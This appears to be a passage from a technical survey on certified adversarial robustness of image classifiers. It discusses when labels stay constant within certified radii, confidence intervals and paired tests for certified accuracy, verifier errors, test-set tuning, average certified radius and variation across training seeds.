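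However, the reply doesn't establish that the true label is constant throughout the ball. The separation is between images in the dataset, but a ball contains vast numbers of uncollected images, and people can classify many of them. The theorem also assumes a constant label, since it counts a prediction near x as correct if it matches the label of x.

Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from the nearest training image of another class. Yet the program and the human editor changed the true class of more than a fifth of the test images by moving each one at most 0.3, less than half that distance. A large distance between classes in a dataset is therefore not a safe guide to how far an image can move before its true label changes.

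At large radii, the premise that the true label is constant within each ball can't hold for every image. The two closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so their pixel-by-pixel average is about 0.37 from each and lies inside both balls of radius 0.4. No classifier can give this midpoint two different classes, so at least one of the two images must be misclassified or uncertified at that radius. The midpoint also can't have two true labels, so the premise fails in at least one of the balls, whatever a person would see in the blended image.

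The argument applies to any two images of different classes once the radius reaches half the distance between them. In CIFAR-10, this first happens at a radius of about 0.106 (27/255), more than three times the usual 8/255. In CIFAR-100, it first happens at about 8.5/255, just above the usual radius. Half the smallest such distance in a dataset is therefore an upper limit on the radius at which the premise can hold for every image. The true limit can be much lower, as the hand-edited digits showed.

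Park and colleagues object to the separation argument on different grounds. They found that images within one class can be much farther apart than images of different classes, and that giving each image the label of its nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance produces many mistakes. They conclude that separation alone does not make a task easy to solve both accurately and robustly.

### What people see at the usual radii

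Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether CIFAR-10 images keep their true label under perturbations of up to 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, against their most robust network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after the attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified those altered images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

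By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so roughly 280 altered images seemed to show an object from another class. The others showed no clear object. A network that correctly classified the original of one of these 280 images, and had a certificate at 8/255 around it, would have to misclassify the altered version.

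The estimate is rough because the raters belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even before the attack. On the other hand, AutoAttack searches for changes that fool a network, so a search for changes that fool people might have found more. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a similar effect from a lecture. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly saw a road in an altered picture of a house and a mountain in an altered picture of the sea, with both alterations within 8/255. Two images are only anecdotal evidence, but they confirm that such changes are possible.

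Larger images leave room for larger ℓ2 changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained for robustness to design changes to ImageNet pictures of animals, with an ℓ2 size of up to 30. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, shifts each by about 20 brightness levels. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

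Random changes of the same size have little effect on what people see, so adding random noise and checking that the picture still looks the same can greatly overestimate the radius within which the label is constant. But the ImageNet certificates in the previous section had radii of 0.5 and 0.75, at least 40 times smaller than 30, and the experiment gives no reason to doubt the premise at those radii.

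### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

When a verifier finds an input in the region that the network classifies differently, it reports a counterexample, and the image counts against the network. If the true label has changed as well, the new prediction may be correct. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues asked how many counterexamples an expert would consider real errors. They let the expert assign several labels to an ambiguous image, and called a counterexample a false positive if the network's new prediction was among them.

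Afzal and colleagues used a group of other networks in place of an expert, since no expert could inspect thousands of images. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of the group chose it. They then ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks and checked the results by hand for one network per dataset, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. On MNIST, they found 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or about 11% (the paper states 12.86%, which does not match its counts). On CIFAR-10, they found 35 among 615, or about 6%.

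In the examples that Afzal and colleagues show, the label could change within a radius of 0.03, less than a tenth of the 0.4 in the earlier MNIST experiment, because the original image was already ambiguous, such as a 0 that also looked like a 6. For such an image the premise is doubtful at any radius, because the centre has no single true label.

To fix this, they require the prediction to stay within the set of acceptable labels for the original image, rather than equal one label. On the MNIST network, the share of false positives fell to about 3%, and the number of verified images rose from 294 to 307. But the new guarantee is weaker, because a network can satisfy it even if its prediction switches between 1 and 7 anywhere in the region around an ambiguous digit.

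Using networks in place of people introduces its own errors. The hand check overturned 13 of the 48 MNIST false positives that the group of networks had identified, and added 44 that the group had missed. Robust networks may not be much better substitutes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, compared with 81% agreement between people. The gap may be smaller inside a certified region, because the images were chosen to be difficult and were not small alterations of photographs, but a network's stability is still not evidence that its class boundaries are where people would put them.

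### Where the premise is reasonable

It is easiest to check whether the true label stays constant inside a certified region when the task defines the label exactly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* uses an artificial task in which inputs lie on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and an input's class is the sphere it lies on. Every input is 0.3 from the nearest input of the other class, so the true label is constant within any ball of radius less than 0.3 around an input. Photographs have no such exact definition of class, so only human judgements can show where their labels change.

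On MNIST, the premise that the true label stays the same throughout the certified region is false for most images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 and for at least a fifth to a quarter at 0.3. It probably holds for clearly written digits at 0.1, but these studies did not ask people to label digits altered by that amount. On CIFAR-10, the premise appears to hold for all but several percent of images at 8/255. It should hold more often at 2/255, where an attacker can change each pixel value by only a quarter as much. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, so certificates at that radius would be hard to interpret as claims about correctness.

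For ImageNet photographs with a large, clear subject, it is reasonable to assume that the true label stays the same within ℓ2 radii near 1. The assumption is less safe when the class depends on a small object, because a change that covers the object can have a small ℓ2 norm. In a scanned invoice, for example, a decimal point may be a single dark pixel. Erasing it changes the image by at most 1 in ℓ2 norm but turns 1.50 into 150.

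## Certified accuracy as an estimate from a sample

Each certificate covers the ball around one input, but papers usually highlight the percentage of test images that pass, and readers tend to treat that percentage as a forecast for new images. The forecast is an inference from a sample, like predicting an election from an opinion poll, so it has a margin of error even if every certificate is an exact proof.

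Suppose an input x and its true label y come at random from the data distribution. Certified accuracy on the distribution, at radius r, is

A = P(f(x') = y for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r).

The definition uses the centre's label y for the whole ball, so it still assumes that the label is constant there. A perfect certifier would prove the statement inside the brackets wherever it is true. Real certifiers miss some cases, so the probability p that a random input is both correctly classified and certified may be lower than A.

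The test-set counterpart of p is K/n, where n is the number of images tested and K is the number that pass. For a deterministic certifier, K/n has a fixed value for those n images. It is also an estimate of p.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose that developers fixed the network before anyone looked at the test images, and that the images are independent draws from the distribution. Each image then passes with the same probability p, and no outcome affects another, so K has a binomial distribution:

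P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. The standard deviation of K/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). The size of the network, the number of pixels and the proof method do not appear in this formula, because only the yes or no for each image matters.

The same reasoning works well outside image classification. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) applies it to the probability p that a model fails every attempt at a randomly drawn task. The number of such tasks in the sample is binomial whatever the distribution of tasks, so the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 applies. At 95% confidence, this interval excludes any value of p for which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and any value for which a count at least as low would be that rare.

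In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, based on a sample of 500 images. The standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of ±4.4 points. Certified accuracy on the whole distribution could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 53%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 images would reduce it to about ±1 point.

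Cohen and colleagues certified only a small sample of ImageNet because certification was slow. Each image took 110 seconds, so 500 images took about 15 hours of computing, and the standard set of 50,000 would have taken about 64 days. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds, and they certified all 10,000 test images in that dataset.

The ± formula fails near 0% and 100%. If none of 500 images passes, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that no image could ever pass. The exact interval runs from 0 to 0.7%. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) uses the Wilson interval because a good classifier has error rates close to zero, where the ± formula is least reliable.

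Some certified accuracies of 0% are exact and need no confidence interval. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier with noise σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 0% at radius 1.0. The certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.95 here, so no image from any distribution could be certified at radius 1.0.

### Comparing two models on the same images

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes a smoothed classifier that picks a noise level for each image. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy is 60.6%, against 55.8% for Multiscale, an earlier method. The paper reports this difference of 4.8 percentage points as a relative improvement of 8.6%. All its ImageNet figures are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 test images. If so, the new method correctly classified and certified 303 images at this radius, and Multiscale 279.

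If each method had been tested on its own sample of 500 images, the sampling errors would be independent and the margin of error on the difference would be ±6.1 points. The interval would run from −1.3 to +10.9 points, so the data would be compatible with no difference.

That calculation is wrong for two models tested on the same images. An easy photograph tends to pass with both models and a hard one to fail with both, and such images do not help to decide which model is better. Only the disagreements do. Let b be the number of images that pass only with the first model, and c the number that pass only with the second. The estimated difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

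√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The two totals determine that b − c is 24, but they don't determine b + c. If b is 30 and c is 6, the margin of error is ±2.3 points and the new method is clearly ahead. If b is 112 and c is 88, the margin is ±5.5 points and the interval includes zero.

McNemar's test leads to the same conclusions. It assumes that the models are equally good, so each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 has a probability below 1 in 10,000, while one at least as uneven as 112 to 88 has a probability of about 1 in 10.

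A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart, so researchers would need to publish each image's certified radius and whether its prediction was correct. This matters less with larger samples. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, Sun and colleagues report 45.3% for their method and 39.2% for Multiscale. With 10,000 images, the margin of error on that 6.1-point difference is about ±1.4 points, even without pairing the results by image. The comparison is still between two particular trained networks, and retraining them would add variation that more test images cannot remove.

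### False certificates in randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, K can include images whose certificates are false. Cohen and colleagues allow each certificate a failure probability of α = 0.001, so 10,000 images may produce up to 10 false certificates on average, and the chance that at least one is false could be close to 100%.

A smaller α can still give high confidence in the whole set of certificates. The probability that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so setting α to 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million, gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 hold. With 100,000 noisy copies of each input, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

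The same addition rule covers methods with more than one random step. In Sun and colleagues' classifier, the choice of noise level needs its own certificate, because a small change to the image might otherwise change the noise level. They allow each of the two certificates a failure probability of 0.0005, so the total is at most 0.001 even if the failures tend to occur together. In one of their examples, the stricter setting reduces the radius from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

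Cohen and colleagues call the share that they report "approximate" certified accuracy, and an appendix to their paper shows how to turn it into a guaranteed lower bound for the same test images. Suppose that G of the n images really are correct and robust at radius r, and B = n − G are not. Let Y be the number that the procedure reports as correct and certified. Each of the B images gets a false report with probability at most α, so the expected number of false reports is at most αB. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to exceed its mean. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, the number of false reports is at most

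αB + √(2Bα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

The remaining reports are true, so G is at least Y minus this amount. Replacing B by n − G in the first term and by n under the root, then solving for G, gives

G/n ≥ [Y/n − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/n) − ln(1/ρ)/(3n)] / (1 − α).

For the ImageNet result, the measured certified accuracy Y/n is 0.49, with n = 500. Setting α and ρ to 0.001 and subtracting the three correction terms, 0.0010, 0.0053 and 0.0046, gives a lower bound of 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, the σ = 0.5 classifier scored 43% at radius 0.5 on 10,000 images, and the lower bound is 42.8%. Cohen and colleagues considered the correction negligible and published the uncorrected figures.

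The bound is about the images already tested. For the distribution, a shorter argument is enough. A random image passes either because it is truly robust and correct, which has probability A, or because of a false report, which has probability at most α(1 − A). So p is at most A + α(1 − A), which rearranges to

A ≥ (p − α)/(1 − α).

Accounting for false certificates reduces the lower end of the ImageNet interval from 44.6% to 44.5%. The uncertainty from sampling 500 images is larger, at more than four points.

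### Missed certificates

Errors in the other direction are much larger. Kaulen and colleagues list results for a CIFAR-10 network that De Palma and colleagues trained in 2024 with a method called MTL-IBP. The network classifies 80.1% of the test images correctly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 51.4% with an incomplete verifier and 63.2% with a complete one, which certifies nearly 1,200 more of the same images.

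Such gaps can reverse the ranking of two training methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from several published recipes and ran an incomplete verifier on them at the same radius. Certified accuracy was 53.2% for a network trained with plain interval bounds (IBP) and 46.3% for one trained with SABR, which computes the bounds over a smaller box inside the ball. But no sound verifier could certify more than 57.5% for the IBP network, because only 57.5% of its predictions remained correct under an attack. A complete verifier had already certified 62.8% for the original SABR network.

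Complete verifiers also fail to certify some robust images, because they stop at a time limit and researchers count an unfinished image as not certified. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and still got the same set of best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, while the computing time for the MTL-IBP networks fell from 1,311 hours to 208. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they needed a limit of 250 seconds.

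The radius certified by smoothing can also be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns one class inside a narrow band and another everywhere else. Noise always moves enough copies of the input outside the band that the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere, so its true radius is infinite. Yet adjusting the band's width can make the certified radius at its centre arbitrarily small.

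A binomial interval estimates p, the pass rate for one network with one verifier and one time limit, so it does not account for any of this. Testing more images narrows the interval around the same low figure. Its lower end is still a valid lower bound for A, but A may exceed its upper end. An attack can give an upper bound, since an image on which the attack succeeds is certainly not robust. For the retrained MTL-IBP network, the incomplete verifier certified 50.1% of the test images and 68.8% withstood the attack, so the true robust share of those images is between the two.

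### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only in a particular computing environment. These networks misled every verifier tested.

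Floating-point rounding seems to have a tiny effect on certified accuracy for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from the machine-checked certifier of Tobler and colleagues. On three ordinarily trained networks, the search found none among the certified test images at the usual radii. Murray then added large constants to an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer, which left the exact-arithmetic certificates unchanged but magnified the rounding errors about a millionfold. Of the 9,549 images certified for that network, at least 24 had false certificates. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 7.9% of the certified images did. Murray also gives a certifier that bounds the rounding error and rejects all of these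 cases.

### When the binomial interval does not apply

The interval calculation assumed that the network was fixed before the test, which is often untrue. Researchers may train many versions, run each on the test set and publish the best, whose score is then partly luck. Suppose that 300 versions all have a true certified accuracy of 64%, and that researchers test each on 10,000 images. The standard error is about 0.5 points, and if the sampling errors were independent, the best of the 300 would score about 1.4 points too high on average. Versions tested on the same images have strongly correlated sampling errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the published interval doesn't account for any of it.

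Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as "seemingly common" in certified training and as "clearly problematic". They did it too, with 300 trials for each method and benchmark, to keep their main results comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, for every network tuned on the set-aside images, some test-tuned network was at least as good in both ordinary and certified accuracy and better in one. The same was almost always true at 8/255.

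The paper concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Selecting on the test set would be expected to inflate scores, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference this explains. Setting aside a fifth of the training images also leaves less data to learn from, which would lower scores even without any luck in the selection.

The best-known ImageNet results involve a milder form of selection. For each radius, Cohen and colleagues report the certified accuracy of the noise level that scored highest on the same 500 images. This probably inflates the figures only slightly, since there were just three noise levels to choose from. However, the figures in the list belong to different classifiers. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 cannot certify anything at radius 1.0, and the one with 12% at radius 3.0 has 38% at radius 0.5.

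Dependence between test inputs can make the estimate less precise. A driving dataset might contain 10,000 frames from 100 video clips of 100 frames each. Neighbouring frames look alike, so if one passes, the next probably does too. If all frames of a clip always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 100 independent observations, and the margin for a certified accuracy near 50% would be ±10 points instead of ±1. For weaker dependence, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of frames per clip and c is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip. With m = 100 and c = 0.2, the factor is 20.8 and the margin is ±4.5 points. Sampling whole clips at random and computing the margin from the differences between clips accounts for this dependence.

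The choice of images can also change what certified accuracy measures. Benchmarks for verifiers may contain only images that the network classifies correctly, since the labelled statement fails immediately on all others. The MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 63.2% on all test images, but 63.2/80.1, or 78.9%, on the images it classifies correctly. Multiplying 78.9% by the ordinary accuracy of 80.1% gives the figure for all test images. If the organisers have also removed images for being too easy or too hard to verify, this conversion is possible only if they say how many.

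Accuracy can also be calculated among only the certified images. At the largest radius in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, the paper's own method certifies 5% of the data, so the margin of error for this accuracy is more than four times as wide as it would be for the same percentage on the full set.

### Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that the highest figures for ℓ2 radii come from randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks. The table lists strong recent results but is not a complete ranking. For its smoothing rows, Sun and colleagues measured a classifier that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. The margins of error cover only the sampling of images. The ImageNet margins assume 500 images for smoothing,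 as the rounding of the figures suggests, and the standard 50,000 for the Lipschitz networks.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Test images | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 10,000 | ±0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 (0.28) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 68.6% | 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 55.8% | 10,000 | ±1.0 |
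| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 57.0% | 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 28.6% | 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Bound propagation, Kaulen and colleagues | 64.5% | 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bound propagation, Kaulen and colleagues | 35.4% | 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | 50,000 | ±0.4 |
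| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 64.4% | 500 | ±4.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 52.4% | 500 | ±4.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 22.4% | 50,000 | ±0.4 |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 has risen from 49% to 64.4% since 2019. That rise is far outside sampling error, since the margin on the difference is about ±6 points when the two results are treated as unpaired. Smoothing's 30-point lead over Lipschitz networks at radius 1.0 is also far outside sampling error. However, smoothing needs more computing time, because it runs a large denoising model and a classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image.

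Progress at the larger ℓ∞ radius, 8/255, has been slow. Kaulen and colleagues found that after careful tuning, the original IBP method performed about as well at this radius as its successors. Their own figures in the table come from networks tuned on the test set, so they are probably a little too high as estimates for new images.

### What the figure means for the next input

If a network has a certified accuracy of 65% on the distribution, there is a 65% chance that it will classify the next image correctly and that the certifier will succeed. Among 1,000 independent images, about 650 should meet both conditions, and a count between 620 and 680 would be unsurprising. These figures assume that the new images come from the same distribution as the test images. An attacker or a change of camera can make that assumption false.

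The 65% is a probability over randomly drawn images and doesn't apply to any particular image. On a given image, the certifier either succeeds or fails. If it fails, the image has no guarantee. If it succeeds, the prediction is stable, and the probability that it is correct is the accuracy among certified predictions, discussed earlier, rather than 65%.

Nor does the figure apply to each kind of image. Consider a classifier of road signs, and suppose that snow partly covers 0.5% of the signs it will see. If certified accuracy is 65% on all other signs and zero on the snowy ones, the overall figure is

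0.995 × 65% + 0.005 × 0% = 64.7%.

Failing on every snowy sign would lower certified accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. A test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of ±0.9 points, so a drop this small would not be detectable. A test on 500 images would include two or three snowy signs on average, and about 8% of such tests would include none.

Much larger groups can fail entirely without contradicting the overall figure. If 65% of all images pass, the 35% that fail could include every image in any one group that makes up 35% of the data or less, giving that group a certified accuracy of zero. Even if 99% pass, the same could be true of a group that makes up 1%.

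The remedy is to test the group separately. The 10,000 images contain about 50 snowy signs. If none of them passes, the exact 95% interval for certified accuracy on snowy signs runs from 0 to 7%, and the failure is obvious. This works only for groups that someone has thought to label, and for a group with very few test images the interval will be too wide to be useful.

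## Average radii, robustness curves and differences between training runs

Certified accuracy at a single radius also doesn't show how much certified radii vary between images. At radius 0.5, an image certified up to 0.51 counts the same as one certified up to 3, and a correctly classified image certified up to 0.49 counts the same as a misclassified one.

A plot of certified accuracy against the radius preserves these differences. The curve starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and never rises as the radius grows.

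Two hypothetical networks classify 100 test images. Network A classifies 95 correctly, with a certified radius of 0.6 for 60 of them and 0.4 for the other 35. Network B classifies 70 correctly, with a certified radius of 1.5 for 60 of them and 0.1 for the other ten. The last column gives the mean radius, counting each wrong prediction as zero.

| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Mean radius |
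|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 95% | 95% | 60% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Network B | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.91 |

The networks tie at radius 0.5. If attackers can move an image by at most 0.25, A is clearly better. If they can move it by 1.0, A has no certified images and B still has 60, although B misclassifies 30 unaltered images.

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds give a radius for every image, so computing the whole robustness curve takes no more work than computing one point on it. Each run of a complete verifier checks whether an image is robust at a single radius, so drawing the curve takes several runs per image. The curve also has sampling error. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a curve from n independent images has at least a 95% chance of being within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true curve at every radius at once. That is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images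 and 13.6 points for 100.

### The distribution of critical ε

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured such curves with a complete verifier. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the critical ε, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation at which the image provably stays correctly classified. They searched values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a one-hour limit on each proof attempt. If the verifier proved robustness at 0.003 and found a counterexample at 0.005, they recorded 0.003.

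Their main experiment used 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are common in verification research, none of them trained for robustness. The networks' test accuracies ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. On the first 100 test images, excluding those a network misclassified, the mean critical ε was between 0.027 and 0.068.

Some of the curves crossed. On training images at ε = 0.012, a value common in other studies, one network was robust on 100% of the images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

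For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of critical ε follows a bell curve. If this shape is right, a modest sample is enough to estimate the robust share at any ε. With m for the median critical ε and s for the standard deviation of its logarithm, the share of correctly classified images that are robust at ε is

Φ((ln m − ln ε)/s).

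One of the networks had a mean critical ε of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has m ≈ 0.064 and s ≈ 0.50, so about 83% of the images should be robust at ε = 0.04.

The estimate is much less reliable for the most fragile images. The same distribution puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005, but the lowest value Bosman and colleagues recorded among this network's 95 images was 0.003. Unless a time-out made that value too low, the fitted curve badly underestimates how many images an attacker could get misclassified with a very small change.

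The evidence for a log-normal shape is also limited. When the researchers tried 400 other training images on five of the networks, their test no longer supported it. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of values that fall on a grid. That may be part of the reason, but a larger sample also makes real departures easier to detect.

They found no significant difference between training and test images, and suggest that a network's robustness on training images may be enough to judge its robustness overall. But with about 100 images of each kind, their test detects a difference only if the two curves are about 19 points apart somewhere. The mean critical ε was lower on the test images for ten networks and higher for none. All the networks used the same images, so these test images may just happen to be harder.

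A curve also doesn't show which images are robust. For pairs of these networks, the rank correlation between critical ε values on the same test images averaged 0.39 and was as low as 0.13, so two networks with similar curves can be robust on quite different images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions of critical ε values for MNIST classifiers usually differ significantly between classes.

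The method does not yet extend well to harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not determine whether the network was robust at any value of ε for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network. Most of the distributions for adversarially trained networks were not log-normal. Bosman and colleagues conclude that they cannot make general statements about the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

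### Average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing often summarizes the curve by its average certified radius, which is the mean in the last column of the table above and equals the area under the curve. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues surveyed conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised a model and claimed a new best result. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average but were not ahead at every radius.

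Their first theorem shows that a constant classifier can reach any average, however large. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test images. If the classifier always names that class, all N noisy copies of each such image agree, and its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where α is the allowed failure probability. The average is therefore at least

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) / K,

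which grows without limit as N increases.

The average certified radius of a classifier that always gives the same answer grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the usual 100,000 copies give an average of 0.38, and an average of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies. Raising σ inflates the average faster, because noise cannot change a constant answer, but comparing methods at the same σ prevents this.

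With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The classes are equally common, σ is 1 and α is 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

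The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it misclassifies half the images.

Because of the shape of the radius formula, a training method can raise the average radius most easily by working on images that the network already classifies well. Raising the share of correct votes on an image from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to its radius, about as much as raising the share from zero to 76% on another image. Raising it from 10% to 49% adds nothing, because the smoothed classifier still gets that image wrong.

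Sun and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain recent progress by making three changes to plain training on noisy images. Partway through training, they discarded the images that were hardest for the network to classify. They then sampled the easiest of the remaining images more often, and searched for noise that would make the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest average radius of any method they compared, at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over plain training.

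The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 show where the gains came from. CAT-RS (2023) had the highest average radius among the earlier methods.

| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
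| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average radius misclassifies or abstains on nine more images per hundred than plain training does. Discarding the hard images was not the main cause at this noise level. Accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4% with discarding alone and 63.4% with the search for misleading noise alone. At σ = 1.0, where discarding removed 42% of the training images, it lowered accuracy by about five points.

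The gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and a user who faces large perturbations may prefer either of the newer methods. But readers can't tell from the average radius alone whether a method has traded accuracy on hard images for larger radii on easy ones.

One of the two replacements they propose is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, for a fixed number of noisy copies and a fixed α, as Cohen and colleagues did on ImageNet. This works for comparing training methods, but not for describing a single classifier.

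When the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing how the share of correct votes is distributed over the test images. Anyone can then calculate the curve for a different number of copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a vote share of at least 0.81. For the network trained on easy images, 31.6% of the test images reach that share. This is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. By this measure, one model is better than another only if more test images reach each vote share from one half upwards, so in many pairs neither model is better overall.

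### Training the same network again

A number called the random seed determines the random initial weights and image order used to train a network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the final accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points.

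They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image, and counted the predictions that it proved stable.

| ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The gap between the best and worst networks was as large as 83 points. The choice of images cannot explain this gap, because every network received the same 100 images. Even if each network had received its own random sample, the sampling error would have a standard deviation of only about 5 points at ε = 0.007.

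The differences between the networks also held on other images. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the ten networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 at each ε, so a network that scored well on one half almost always scored well on the other.

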